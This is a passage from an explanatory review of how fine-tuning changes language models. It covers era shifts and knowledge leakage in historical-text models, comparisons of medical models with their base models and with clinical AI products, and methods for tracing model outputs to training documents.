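| Model | Cloze | Generation | Knowledge | Date | Human style |
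|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie 1930, assistant version | 6.3 | 32.9 | 22.6 | 87.7 | 32.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.6 | 44.0 | 68.9 | 65.8 | 11.9 |
| GPT-4.1, fine-tuned | 38.9 | 53.8 | 62.7 | 98.9 | 88.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.0 | 71.4 | 96.1 | 99.3 | 23.7 |

GPT-6 Astra could lead without having lost its knowledge of later events, since knowing when the ferrite rod antenna appeared makes it easier to leave it out of an answer set in 1924. The strongest models can write a suitable answer after reasoning about it, which is useful in a chatbot for students. But their answers still read as pastiche, with misplaced thees and thous and women who are too pious. Reasoning models can often detect the difference. When the researchers showed them one of their own poor answers beside the real one, they chose the real one 71 to 84 percent of the time.

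Underwood and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 340 questions and answers from 160 other books, spread evenly over the century. Its style scores rose greatly, though they advise against giving much weight to the human-style score, which fine-tuning can easily raise. Its cloze score fell by nearly 27 points, far more than chance would explain, even though the training examples included cloze questions. Its knowledge score fell by about 6 points, but the confidence intervals overlapped. Its generation score rose by 9.8 points, just short of the 11 that the researchers treat as reliable. A historian who read a few samples would probably prefer the tuned model without noticing that it had become much worse at working out what a missing sentence should say.

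### Keeping later knowledge out

Pretraining a model only on old text should keep out later knowledge, provided the text really is old. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) pretrained TypewriterLM, a model with 7 billion weights, on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913. They removed library stamps, web addresses and editors' notes, and built the model's token vocabulary from the old text. They then tested it on 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025, taken from Wikipedia's timelines.

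Their first test measured how much each event's description surprised the model, in bits per byte:

BPB = −ln p(description) / (ln 2 × length in bytes).

Surprise is the pretraining loss in different units. TypewriterLM's average surprise was 1.24 for events before its cutoff and 1.60 for later ones, while a modern Llama model's stayed fairly flat from decade to decade. This difference is good evidence that the cutoff had an effect, but the average for later events could be higher even if the training data covered a few of them.

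The second test therefore asked about individual events. On the strict standard, an answer had to give the right year and a correct detail that wasn't in the question. The better of the two assistant versions met this standard for 6.2 percent of the earlier events and 0.1 percent of the later ones (a single event). The second figure is weak evidence against leakage, because a model that recalls so few of the events it was supposed to learn would also recall few that had leaked in.

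Luo and colleagues traced some leaks to their likely sources. TypewriterLM had learned that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918, probably from a government series on mineral resources. The series began in 1882, and the library's records listed later volumes under that date too, so those volumes passed the filter. An earlier version could generate a description of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, apparently because of a congressional journal that began in 1789. Talkie also learned about the United Nations and the division of Germany. A medical developer who selected articles by journal, or by a date in a catalogue, could make the same kind of mistake.

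Turning a historical model into an assistant can also reintroduce modern ideas, because there are no chatbot conversations from 1913 to train on. TypewriterLM's makers restricted its training answers to words from a period passage and a short list of function words such as "the" and "thou". But a Claude model wrote the questions for the first 1,000 examples, and a language model helped choose which examples to keep. For a larger set of 287,860 examples, a version of TypewriterLM trained on the first set wrote the questions, and a language model again filtered the results. Modern assumptions can therefore affect which questions the model trains on and what counts as a good answer, even if the answers contain only old words.

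Talkie's makers relied more heavily on modern models. They began with etiquette manuals, cookbooks and similar books, but then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge its answers and trained Talkie on conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. A smaller version wrote in listicles after this process.

Assistant training doesn't seem to have taught Talkie many events from after its cutoff. On a looser standard that didn't require the year, the training raised its recall of events before the cutoff from 8.8 to 53.3 percent, and of later ones from 0.3 to 0.9 percent. Recall of later events fell relative to recall of earlier ones, so the training probably made existing knowledge easier to reach, though only a handful of later events leaked. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the test can't detect later social values. For example, it would miss a shift towards present-day views in Talkie's advice on marriage, because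 that advice contains no date to check.

### Small training sets that shift the whole era

Other experiments seem to show that fine-tuning can change a model much more deeply. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 finding by Betley and colleagues that training a model on outdated bird names could make it act as if it were living in the nineteenth century, even on subjects well beyond birds.

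In an older experiment, *Set the Clock*, Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024) tested how far fine-tuning could shift a model's answers to a different year. They collected about 20,000 questions, each with at least five different correct answers between 2000 and 2023. The largest Llama 2 model had training data up to September 2022, but its answers fitted 2019 best. They fine-tuned it on 5,000 questions with the correct answers for 2022, without mentioning the year, and tested it on 9,000 questions from other Wikipedia pages. Its score for 2022, based on how many words each answer shared with the correct one, rose from 17.2 to 27.9 out of 100. When they used the 2010 answers instead, the score for 2010 was 2.8 times the original model's.

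The improvement was no larger for test questions that resembled the training questions, so the model hadn't memorised these answers. Training on answers from randomly chosen years didn't make the model more current, so practice with the question format didn't cause the improvement. The best training examples were questions the model could already answer some of the time.

The researchers also counted an answer as right if it had been true in any year since 2000. By that measure the model scored 55.9 before it was tuned to 2022 and 55.4 afterwards. It gave answers that had been true at some point about as often as before, but more often gave the answer for 2022. Fine-tuning can apparently change which period a model answers from without removing what it learned about other periods, which helps to reconcile these results with the leakage in the historical models.

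This also explains why so little data is enough. Every outdated bird name is evidence that the text is old, so the examples all push the weights in the same direction, much as the sarcastic chats did in the experiments on tone. None of them contradicts what the model knows about towed cars, so a model that claims to be living in 1850 could probably still complete the sentence about the car pound. Giving Fittschen and colleagues' word test to a model trained on bird names would be a good way to check this explanation.

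How widely the shift spreads may depend on the prompts used in training. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 120 models, each under one of 15 system prompts, to adopt habits such as mentioning goblins. They measured how narrow each habit was by subtracting its average rate under other prompts from its rate under the training prompt. Habits were narrower when the training prompt moved the model's internal state further from its default, with a correlation of 0.72 in Qwen3-4B and 0.59 in Llama 3.1 8B. When they first trained a model to respond to a "playful" prompt as it would by default, habits it later learned under that prompt spread more widely.

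They didn't test historical periods. If the same rule applies, teaching a model old bird names in ordinary conversation would change the default assistant, while training it on passages with an instruction to write like an author of 1913 would mostly change how it responds to that instruction. The clinic would then have a reason to train on its guidelines using the same system prompt its doctors will use.

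If most of the clinic's guidelines are five years old, training on them could also make the model answer unrelated questions as though it were five years ago. The clinic can test for this by asking the tuned and base models questions that no guideline covers and whose answers change often, such as who runs the health ministry or which company makes a certain implant. It can then sort each model's answers by the year in which they were true. The same effect might help the clinic if the base model has learned both the older and the newer knee advice. Training it on a few thousand current answers about other subjects might make it more likely to give the newer advice, although *Set the Clock* tested only short facts from Wikipedia tables.

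## Comparing a specialised model with its base model: medicine

Researchers working with historical texts could show what fine-tuning changed because they could compare their models with the originals. Medical developers often compare their specialised model with somebody else's model instead. Suppose the clinic's model answers 80 percent of a set of exam questions correctly and a well-known general model answers 75 percent. Training on the guidelines might explain the difference, but the clinic may also have started with a better base model. If that base model scored 82 percent before the clinic trained it, the training lowered its score.

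### Matching the models and the prompts

*The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2025) compared ten medical language models with the general models they came from. Each medical model was a Llama or Mistral model trained further on medical text. The two models in each pair had the same size and design, so they differed only in the medical training. The researchers tested them on 22 sets of questions with definite answers. Most sets tested medical knowledge, largely with exam-style questions, and eight used doctors' notes about patients.

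Small details of a prompt can change a model's score, so the researchers chose prompts for each model separately. For each set of questions, they tried 11 layouts with 10 different groups of three worked examples, and kept whichever of the 110 combinations did best on separate practice questions. (Where a medical model's developers had recommended a layout, they used that one and varied only the examples.)

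They also checked whether each difference could be due to chance. If *m* is the number of questions that only the medical model got right, *b* the number that only the base model got right, and *n* the total, the difference in accuracy is

D = (m − b) / n.

The researchers drew 10,000 random samples of the test questions, with repeats allowed, recalculated D for each, and took the range that held the middle 95 percent of the results. They counted a win for the medical model if the whole range was above zero, a loss if the whole range was below zero, and a tie if the range included zero.

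MedQA's test set has 1,273 questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. If the medical model correctly answered 80 questions that the base model missed, and the base model correctly answered 60 that the medical model missed, the medical model would be 1.6 points ahead. The 95 percent confidence interval would be about −0.2 to 3.4 points, which includes zero, so the result would count as a tie. A test would need about 3,400 questions to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true gain of that size.

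### Ten medical models against their base models

These are the shares of comparisons that the medical models won, tied and lost, in percent:

| Test | Knowledge questions (win / tie / loss) | Clinical notes (win / tie / loss) |
|---|---|---|
| No worked examples in the prompt | 9.0 / 56.2 / 34.8 | 28.0 / 36.0 / 36.0 |
| Three worked examples | 12.4 / 49.4 / 38.2 | 26.7 / 16.7 / 56.7 |
| After fine-tuning both models on the task | 53.8 / 46.2 / 0 | 6.7 / 90.7 / 2.7 |

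The medical models' worst result, a 56.7 percent loss rate, comes from only 30 comparisons, with 8 wins, 5 ties and 17 losses. This test used three of the eight sets because most of the longer notes left no room in the prompt for worked examples. The results on knowledge questions rest on more comparisons and match those in an earlier version of the study, *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Garg and colleagues, 2024), which tested seven of the ten models.

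Many of the losses had to do with the form of the answer. A model scored a point only if its text matched exactly one of the options, and some medical models refused to answer or wrote something irrelevant. When the researchers restricted the models to the option letters, the share of losses on knowledge questions with three examples fell from 38.2 to 14.6 percent. The share of wins stayed about the same, at 11.2 percent, so the medical models had not missed out on wins because of formatting problems.

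The closest match to the clinic's model is Meditron, which its developers trained on articles from PubMed, the main public index of medical research, and on clinical practice guidelines from bodies such as the World Health Organization. Neither the 7-billion-weight nor the 70-billion-weight version beat its base model on any set of knowledge questions, with or without worked examples. But when the researchers used LoRA to fine-tune both Meditrons and their base models on practice questions from each set, each Meditron beat its base model in three of the four comparisons and tied in the fourth.

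Across the medical models, the average gain on knowledge questions after this fine-tuning was 1.6 points, with no losses. The models had evidently learned something from the medical text that they could use only after practice with the right kind of question, much as in the biography experiments. The gain was smaller for models built on the newer Llama 3 than for most built on Llama 2. On clinical notes, nine in ten comparisons were ties.

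A few models improved without the extra practice. With three examples in the prompt, BioMistral beat its base model on nearly half of the knowledge sets and lost on none, although both models had low scores. Two 70-billion-parameter models, Med42-v1 and Clinical-Camel, beat their base model, Llama 2, in at least three quarters of comparisons on clinical notes when the prompt contained no examples. Llama 2 had not been trained as an assistant, while the two models' medical training included conversations, so they may simply have learned to answer questions. When the prompt contained examples, Med42-v1 still did well, but Clinical-Camel lost on two of the three sets of notes.

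None of these tests specifically measured knowledge of reversed medical advice, so a model could tie with its base model on all 22 sets whether or not it had learned the new knee guideline.

### How a shared prompt produces a false gain

Nine papers introduced the medical models in the study, including two models that also handle images. According to Jeong and colleagues, only six of the papers compared the new model with its base, and none tested whether the difference could be due to chance. Developers also commonly used the same prompt for every model.

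Testing both models with the same prompt favours the model the developer chose it for. Suppose two equally good models each score between 60 and 66 percent depending on the prompt, with an average of 63, but do best with different prompts. A developer who picks the best prompt for the medical model and uses it for both will record about 66 percent for the medical model and 63 for the base model. The choice of prompt accounts for the whole three-point gap, even though it looks like an effect of the medical training.

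Clinical-Camel's results against its base model on knowledge questions depended on the prompt. When each model had its own prompt with three examples, Clinical-Camel won none of the comparisons and lost 36.4 percent. When the researchers gave both models the prompt that suited Clinical-Camel, it won 54.5 percent and lost none. On one set of questions, the layouts that suited the two models differed mainly in the symbols around the words "Question" and "Answer".

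The researchers then combined the shared prompt with a second common mistake, counting any difference in accuracy as a win. When the prompt included no worked examples, the medical models' share of wins rose from 9.0 to 74.2 percent on knowledge questions and from 28.0 to 60.0 percent on clinical notes. Researchers could therefore draw opposite conclusions about medical training from the same models.

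### When the base model already knows the sources

Almost all the medical models in the study had trained mainly on PubMed. General pretraining datasets, such as the Pile, often include PubMed articles too. The medical training may therefore have repeated text the base models had already seen, which would explain some of the ties. If so, the results are also weaker evidence about training on documents a model has never seen.

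In *MedLLM*, Rahman, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) pretrained a model with 0.1 billion weights on 29.5 billion tokens of general text, mostly from the web, then continued pretraining on the passages from that text most similar to medical questions. The model improved mainly on questions that come with a research abstract to read. On exam questions about patients, which require recall, its scores stayed close to chance. Rahman and colleagues think the model was too small to hold the knowledge, but the second round of training also added no new documents.

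Continued pretraining has helped more clearly where the base model had learned less. Jeong and colleagues cite older, smaller models such as BioBERT and ClinicalBERT, which improved at tasks like finding medical terms in patients' records after training on medical text. They also cite a similar gain in predicting court judgments. More recently, Yang and colleagues and Lin and colleagues taught Llama models a great deal about little-known books, articles and company filings by training them on rewritten documents. These results suggest that whether the corpus contains information the model lacks matters more than whether it is medical or legal.

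General models now know a lot of what is in medical guidelines. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked ten AI systems 319 multiple-choice questions in Chinese about current guidelines. Eight of the systems were general models, yet all ten got between 311 and 318 right, even though some of the wrong options were outdated recommendations. The questions named the guideline, a strong hint that a doctor asking about a knee probably wouldn't give. Still, a specialised model has almost no room to improve on questions like these.

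The clinic can split its test questions into those about guidelines published before the base model's knowledge cutoff and those about later guidelines. If training on the guidelines added knowledge, the tuned model should improve on the base model mainly in the later group. A similar improvement in both groups would suggest that it had learned how to answer this kind of question.

### The dispute over OpenEvidence and UpToDate

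Doctors usually choose between finished products, and the best-known comparison of these caused a public dispute. In *General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (*Nature Medicine*, June 2026), Vishwanath and colleagues at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, compared two clinical tools with three general-purpose models. The clinical tools were OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, the chatbot of a long-established medical reference work. The general-purpose models were GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

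The researchers used 500 MedQA questions, 500 conversations from OpenAI's HealthBench benchmark, and 100 questions that clinicians had asked NYU Langone's GPT system during their work. Twelve physicians rated the answers to the clinicians' questions without knowing which system had written them, and three of them scored each answer from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity. The HealthBench scores come from EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*.

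| System | Clinicians' questions, average out of 4 | HealthBench, % |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.62 | 79.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.54 | 88.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.52 | 77.0 |
| OpenEvidence | 3.24 | 62.6 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 3.17 | 61.3 |

On MedQA, Gemini scored 97.4 percent, while the medical products OpenEvidence and UpToDate scored 89.6 and 88.4 percent. Google's AI Overview, the free summary above its search results, averaged 3.27 on the clinicians' questions, about the same as the two medical products. All twelve physicians ranked the general models above the medical products overall, although their scores for the same answer often differed slightly.

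Medical knowledge doesn't seem to explain the whole gap. OpenEvidence did worst on clarity, with an average of 2.84, and Vishwanath and colleagues concluded that its weakness was communication. In physicians' notes on low-scoring answers, the researchers found 13 complaints about disorganised writing for OpenEvidence and only 4 about factual errors, compared with 3 about factual errors each for GPT-5.2 and Claude. But they also found 12 cases where OpenEvidence had left out something important for safety, compared with 4 each for the other two. UpToDate refused to answer 19 percent of the questions, which would lower its scores regardless of its medical knowledge.

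Spichak reported that OpenEvidence asked the journal to retract the paper and alleged "a massive undisclosed conflict of interest and irredeemable methodological flaws". It claimed that the researchers had asked for API access to build a competing product, and that the paper appeared after the company refused. API access would have let other programs use OpenEvidence's system. Eric Oermann, one of the researchers, replied that they stood by the study and had disclosed their interests as the rules required. UpToDate complained that the sample was small, that others couldn't reproduce it, and that the study lacked a rigorous reference standard for the answers.

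The journal's peer reviewers had already raised some of the same problems. The first version of the study had no physician ratings. An OpenAI model was the only judge of answers to OpenAI's benchmark, and another OpenAI model did very well on it. The general models might also have trained on the public test questions. One reviewer noted that the researchers had used the medical products through a web browser and the general models through APIs, so hidden instructions and length limits could have affected the results.

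In response, Vishwanath and colleagues added the clinicians' questions and the physician ratings, and replaced the single judge with a panel of models from three companies. They agreed to treat the physicians' ratings as their main evidence. The clinicians' questions had never been public, so contamination can't easily explain the results on them. The researchers kept the browser access because they had no alternative, and they declined to make the answers equally long because length and layout affect how useful an answer is to a doctor. UpToDate's point about reproducibility is still valid, since the researchers published their scoring guide and some sample questions but not the full set.

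### A later study with the opposite result

Soon afterwards, *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found that physicians preferred OpenEvidence's answers. The study used 620 questions that doctors had asked OpenEvidence in one week of June. For each question, a physician in the relevant specialty compared two anonymous answers and chose the better one or called them equal. The main score was the share of wins minus the share of losses. For accuracy, OpenEvidence scored 24.7 percentage points, Claude Opus 4.8 −1.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro −2.1 and GPT-5.5 −21.1.

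None of the researchers worked for OpenEvidence, but the company supplied the questions, ran the survey and paid the physicians. It emailed 12,000 physicians. Of the 149 who completed the evaluation, about half had OpenEvidence accounts. Physicians without accounts also favoured OpenEvidence, but by a smaller margin. Unlike the NYU researchers, Feng and colleagues published their questions, answers and ratings, so others can check the result.

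Each study took its real questions from the kind of system that did better in that study. Clinicians may bring different problems to a GPT chatbot and to OpenEvidence, and each product may suit the questions its users tend to ask. This can't fully explain the disagreement, because the studies also disagreed when they used HealthBench. OpenEvidence was far behind in the NYU test, but the physicians in Feng and colleagues' study gave it a positive score of 14.1 points for accuracy on a sample of HealthBench questions.

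The two studies used HealthBench differently. In the NYU study, AI judges scored each answer against a fixed list of criteria, whereas physicians in Feng and colleagues' study compared pairs of answers. Feng and colleagues also tested newer versions of two of the general models and used OpenEvidence through an API. The use of AI judges alone probably doesn't explain the reversal, since AI judges in Feng and colleagues' study mostly agreed with the physicians that OpenEvidence was best. Answer length also matters, because GPT-5.5 gave the shorter answer in 83.4 percent of its comparisons, and every system had a positive accuracy score when its answer was the longer one.

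### Breast cancer, gastroenterology and laboratory reports

Answer length is an even bigger problem in *AI-enabled clinical decision support in breast cancer care* (Freudenberg, Knitza and colleagues, 2026). The paper compares treatment plans for 20 invented patients from ChatGPT-5 Thinking, OpenEvidence and Prof. Valmed, a retrieval system certified in Europe as a medical device. Seven breast cancer specialists ranked ChatGPT's plan first in 135 of 140 ratings. On a five-point scale, ChatGPT averaged between 4.2 and 4.4 in each category, while the other two averaged between 2.3 and 2.9.

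ChatGPT's plans averaged 927 words, against 322 for OpenEvidence and 419 for Prof. Valmed. To hide which system wrote each plan, the researchers had also removed all citations, one of the main advantages of a retrieval system. The gap in preference is large enough that specialists may well have preferred ChatGPT's content too, but the study can't show how much of the preference was due to length. Freudenberg and colleagues contrast their result with an earlier study of the same three systems, which found them about equally accurate at diagnosing rheumatic diseases.

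A specialised model scored higher than three general-purpose models in *GastroGPT* (Simsek, Ucdal and colleagues, 2025). Its developers fine-tuned it on 1.2 million tokens of gastroenterology journals, guidelines and textbooks, and on 10,000 synthetic cases. On ten simulated patients, specialists gave it an average of 8.1 out of 10, compared with 7.0 for Claude, 5.7 for Bard and 5.2 for GPT-4.

But GastroGPT also had specially written prompts, a search component and an interface with a separate step for each clinical task. Its lead was largest in asking for more of the patient's history, where it scored 8.4 and every general model scored about 3. Leaving out that task cuts its lead over Claude from about 1.1 points to 0.5. A general model might also have asked for the history if its prompt had set out the same steps. Simsek and colleagues did not test GastroGPT's base model, and the general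 models they used are now several generations old.

The guideline benchmark by Zhao and colleagues also included longer tasks, on which the systems differed much more. Baichuan-M4, a Chinese medical system, and OpenEvidence came first and second overall, though OpenEvidence only narrowly beat the general model Kimi-K3. OpenEvidence ranked first at interpreting real laboratory reports but seventh on shorter cases that stated the clinical question. Systems could earn some points only by naming a supporting source, usually a Chinese guideline, even though the prompt didn't ask for one. The researchers say their results do not settle the debate over general versus specialised systems.

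### Separating training from the rest of the product

None of these product comparisons can show what training on medical sources contributed. OpenEvidence and GPT-5.5 differ in their underlying models, later training, search systems, hidden instructions and usual answer length. Feng and colleagues attribute OpenEvidence's lead to "targeted engineering and customization", which could include any of these differences. In both their study and the NYU study, the general models could search the web, so they too could consult medical sources. To isolate the effect of medical training, the companies would have to test versions of their products that differ only in that training.

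The clinic can do this because it has both its base model and its document store. It would test four versions on the same questions, choosing a suitable prompt for each one. These scores are invented:

| | Without retrieved guidelines | With retrieved guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 60% | 85% |
| Fine-tuned model | 68% | 86% |

In this example, fine-tuning adds eight points when the model answers from its weights alone, but only one when it can read the guidelines. A clinic that always uses retrieval would gain little from paying for fine-tuning. If the clinic compared only the fine-tuned model using retrieval with the base model without it, it would see a gain of 26 points and might credit fine-tuning with most of it.

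This comparison measures the effect of the whole corpus but does not show whether the sources' reputation matters. To test this, the clinic could train another copy of the base model, with the same settings, on the same amount of unvetted medical text from the web. If the two trained copies did equally well on general medical questions, the guidelines' reputation would have made no difference on those questions. The clinic should still compare the copies on the twelve reversals, where training on unvetted text is most likely to lead to wrong advice.

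## Tracing an answer back to training documents

Comparing the model with its base model shows the clinic what the guidelines contributed as a whole, but it doesn't explain any single answer. Suppose the model recommends standing the day after the knee operation, with no document in its prompt, and a doctor asks where that advice came from. Training data attribution is meant to answer such questions by estimating which training documents caused, or would change, a given output.

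The doctor could be asking for a document that states the advice, for one that resembles the answer, or for one whose removal would change what the model recommends. These may be three different documents, and researchers use different methods to find them:

| Question | Method | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Which document states this? | Text search | The training text |
| Which document resembles this output? | Similarity retrieval | The training text, and a model that turns text into lists of numbers |
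| Which document's removal would change it? | Retraining, or an influence estimate | The training text and the weights, and preferably copies of the weights saved during training |

*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes corroborative attribution, which finds sources that support an output, from contributive attribution, which concerns how training data shaped the model's behaviour. The linked citations in a medical chatbot are corroborative, so they can be accurate even if the model would have given the same answer without them.

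### Text that states the answer

*OLMoTrace* (2025) describes a tool that takes a few seconds to search a model's full training data, several trillion tokens, for word-for-word matches with the model's output. It works for the OLMo models, whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), publishes their training data. The tool uses a suffix array, a list of every position in the training text, sorted by the tokens that follow. Each step of a search can rule out half of the remaining positions, so searching 4 trillion positions takes about 42 steps.

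*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a tool that splits the answer into tokens and, starting from each word, finds the longest run of tokens that also occurs in the training data. It adjusts runs that would break a word and discards any that lie inside a longer run. For an answer about Celine Dion, the remaining runs include "Her career took off when she won the 1988". The search covers every stage of training, so it can show whether a sentence occurs in the web text, in the later training data or in both.

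Exact matching fails when the wording changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. For snippets longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace ranked the true source much lower than a rival method did, because each new name broke the match into short pieces that many files share. The clinic would have a similar problem, because varying the wording of its training text helps the model learn the facts but makes an answer less likely to match any one document.

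BM25, a standard search formula, is less strict. It ranks documents by the words they share with a query, giving rare words more weight. But it never uses the language model, so it would return the knee guideline for the clinic's model, the base model, and a model trained on neither guidelines nor web pages about knees.

### Text that resembles it

Similarity retrieval can find a training document that expresses the same idea as a model's answer in different words. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) built it into Steerling-8B. This model is designed so that people can trace its predictions to more than 33,000 labelled concepts. The researchers divided its training text into about 11 billion chunks and used a separate model to turn each chunk into a list of 1,024 numbers. When Steerling writes a passage, the system averages the model's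 internal states over the passage, and a small network converts the average into a list of the same kind. The system then retrieves the chunks with the most similar lists.

The compressed index takes up 808 gigabytes. When the researchers searched for 1,000 chunks taken from the index itself, the original was among the first ten results 96.8 percent of the time. This shows that the search works, but not that the chunks it finds affected an answer.

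Madsen and colleagues can calculate exactly how much each labelled concept contributed to an output, but they call the data retrieval "a scalable proxy for influence rather than a faithful or causal account". Even so, one use they list for training data attribution is checking whether a model is using its fine-tuning data or falling back on what it learned in pretraining. The clinic wants to know this, but can't find out from similarity alone. A web page that recommends six weeks and a guideline that recommends the next day discuss the same operation in similar vocabulary, so a search would probably return both, whichever one the model had learned from.

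### What removing a document would change

The direct test is to remove a document *z*, train the model again and see how its loss on the answer *q* changes:

effect(z, q) = L(q; θ₋z) − L(q; θ),

where θ is the original set of weights and θ₋z is the set trained without *z*. A positive result means that the document made the answer more likely. Testing every guideline this way would take 20,000 fine-tuning runs, and nobody could repeat pretraining for every web page.

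Influence functions estimate the effect from one trained model. Statisticians devised them in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang adapted them to deep learning in 2017. For a model trained on *n* documents,

effect(z, q) ≈ (1/n) ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

The gradient ∇L(z) measures how quickly the loss on the document would change if each weight increased slightly, which shows the direction in which the document pulls the weights. The Hessian, H, describes how sharply the average training loss curves as the weights move. Multiplying the gradient by the inverse of H estimates how far the document would shift the weights. The shift is small for a weight that thousands of other documents hold in place, but can be large for one that few others affect. Multiplying by the last gradient, ∇L(q), converts the shift into a change in the loss on the answer.

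The formula relies on the gradients of all the documents summing to zero at the minimum of the training loss. Increasing the weight of *z* in the loss by a small amount ε moves the minimum by about −εH⁻¹∇L(z). Removing *z* corresponds to setting ε to −1/n.

The earlier example of 100 web pages is small enough to check by hand. Ninety pages give the old knee advice and ten give the new, and the model has a single weight *p*, the probability it gives the old advice. Training sets *p* to 0.9, where the curvature of the average loss is 0.9/0.9² + 0.1/0.1², or about 11.1. The gradient is −1/0.9, or about −1.11, both for an old-advice page and for a question answered with the old advice. Removing one old-advice page should raise the loss on that answer by (1.11 × 1.11)/(11.1 × 100), or about 0.0011. Retraining on the other 99 pages gives *p* = 89/99, and the loss does rise by 0.0011. The gradient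 for a new-advice page is 10. Removing one should lower the loss on the same answer by 0.0100, and retraining without it lowers the loss by 0.0101.

The estimates become unreliable when many pages repeat the same claim. Removing any one of the 90 old-advice pages seems to have almost no effect because the other 89 remain. The 90 separate estimates added together imply that the model would still give the old advice about 81 percent of the time after all 90 pages were removed, but a model retrained on the ten remaining pages would never give it. The model may not have learned advice as common as the six-week rule from any single page.

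The formula is hard to apply to real models. The Hessian of a model with 8 billion weights has 64 quintillion entries, so researchers have to approximate it. The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum where the loss curves upwards in every direction. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues point out in *Under the Influence* (2026) that neural networks usually violate these assumptions and that the standard mathematical fixes change what the formula estimates. Even the true effect of removing one document is hard to measure, because it varies with the randomness of training.

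### Retraining as the standard of truth

Researchers can check influence estimates by training many models on random subsets of the data. For each subset S, they record f(S), a measure of how the resulting model answers, such as the probability it gives the answer. They also add up the influence scores τ(z) of the documents in the subset. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between the two lists:

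LDS = ρ( f(S₁), …, f(S_m) ; Σ_{z∈S₁} τ(z), …, Σ_{z∈S_m} τ(z) ).

The linear datamodeling score is 1 if the influence scores put the retrained models in exactly the right order and about 0 if they do no better than chance. For example, if the influence scores rank five subsets 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and retraining ranks them 2, 1, 3, 5, 4, the linear datamodeling score is 0.8.

The clinic could do this for its own fine-tuning, with perhaps 50 LoRA runs on random halves of the guidelines, but pretraining is too expensive to repeat. For pretraining data, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, used a test that needs less compute, called a tail-patch. They trained the finished model for one more step on a single passage and measured how much more likely the answer became.

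A tail-patch measures the effect of adding a document again, which may differ from the effect of never having had it. Training again on a passage the model has fully absorbed may have no effect, even if the model would not have learned the fact without it. Matlin and colleagues warn that the effects of removing a document, changing its weight and changing the whole mixture need separate estimates.

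### Early tests of fact tracing

Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, built the first benchmark for methods of finding the documents that taught a model a fact. Since nobody knew which pretraining documents had taught a model a given fact, they fine-tuned mT5, a multilingual model, on sentences from Wikipedia and kept the facts that it got wrong before fine-tuning and right afterwards. They treated the sentences stating those facts as the true sources. Each method had to rank the true sources above several hundred other sentences.

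The researchers scored the methods by mean reciprocal rank. A question scores 1 if the top result is a true source, 1/2 if the first true source comes second, 1/3 if it comes third, and so on. BM25, a search formula that had no access to the model, averaged 0.78. TracIn, a gradient method designed to explain the model, averaged 0.49 when it used checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) from fine-tuning and 0.62 when it used checkpoints from pretraining.

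BM25's advantage came partly from shared words. When the researchers invented facts about numbered entities and gave each entity four names, such as "entity-4" and "IV-entity", TracIn scored 1.00 and BM25 scored 0.88. The invented facts also avoided what the researchers call saturation. If a model already knows a fact, its loss on a sentence stating the fact is close to zero, and so is the gradient. Most of the clinic's guidelines agree with the web, so their gradients may be too small for an influence method to pick out. A low influence score would be correct for those guidelines, because fine-tuning on them taught the model little.

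The size of the search also affects accuracy. *TRAK* (2023) describes another influence method and tests it on the same benchmark. When Chang and colleagues reimplemented the method, its mean reciprocal rank was 0.40 with 300 wrong sentences per question, but 0.001 when it searched all 19.6 million sentences in their collection.

Chang and colleagues then searched an entire pretraining dataset. They pretrained an 8-billion-parameter model on C4, a public collection of web text, and ranked all 365 million passages for each of 5,415 facts. Their own influence method, TrackStar, reduces each passage's gradient to 65,536 numbers, which took 87 terabytes to store. A separate model judged whether each passage stated the fact.

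| Method | Mean reciprocal rank | Facts with a passage stating them in the top ten | Average gain from one tail-patch step |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.687 | 84.5% | 0.83 points |
| Text similarity (Gecko) | 0.636 | 82.6% | 0.54 points |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | 51.5% | 2.11 points |

For nearly half of the facts, none of TrackStar's ten most influential passages stated the fact. The mean reciprocal rank also limits how often the top passage could have done so. Every fact stated in its top passage adds a full 1 to the total, so an average of 0.338 means that this happened for at most 33.8 percent of the facts. For about two thirds or more, the passage with the highest influence score did not state the fact. (The judge was imperfect, with error rates of 11 to 13 percent in a manual check.)

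One question was where Alemayehu Shumye died. The model correctly answered Addis Ababa, and the passage that most influenced its answer was a profile of a California professor named Alemayehu Mariam. The model may have guessed from the first name. In other cases the top passage was noise, such as a podcast announcement for a question about where Cadillac was founded.

The tail-patch results suggest that many of these passages affect the answers. But the test somewhat favours TrackStar, because TrackStar chooses passages by their gradients in the finished model, and a tail-patch is a gradient step from that same model. Chang and colleagues also found that influential passages stated the facts more often as model size and training time increased.

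### Removing the evidence and training again

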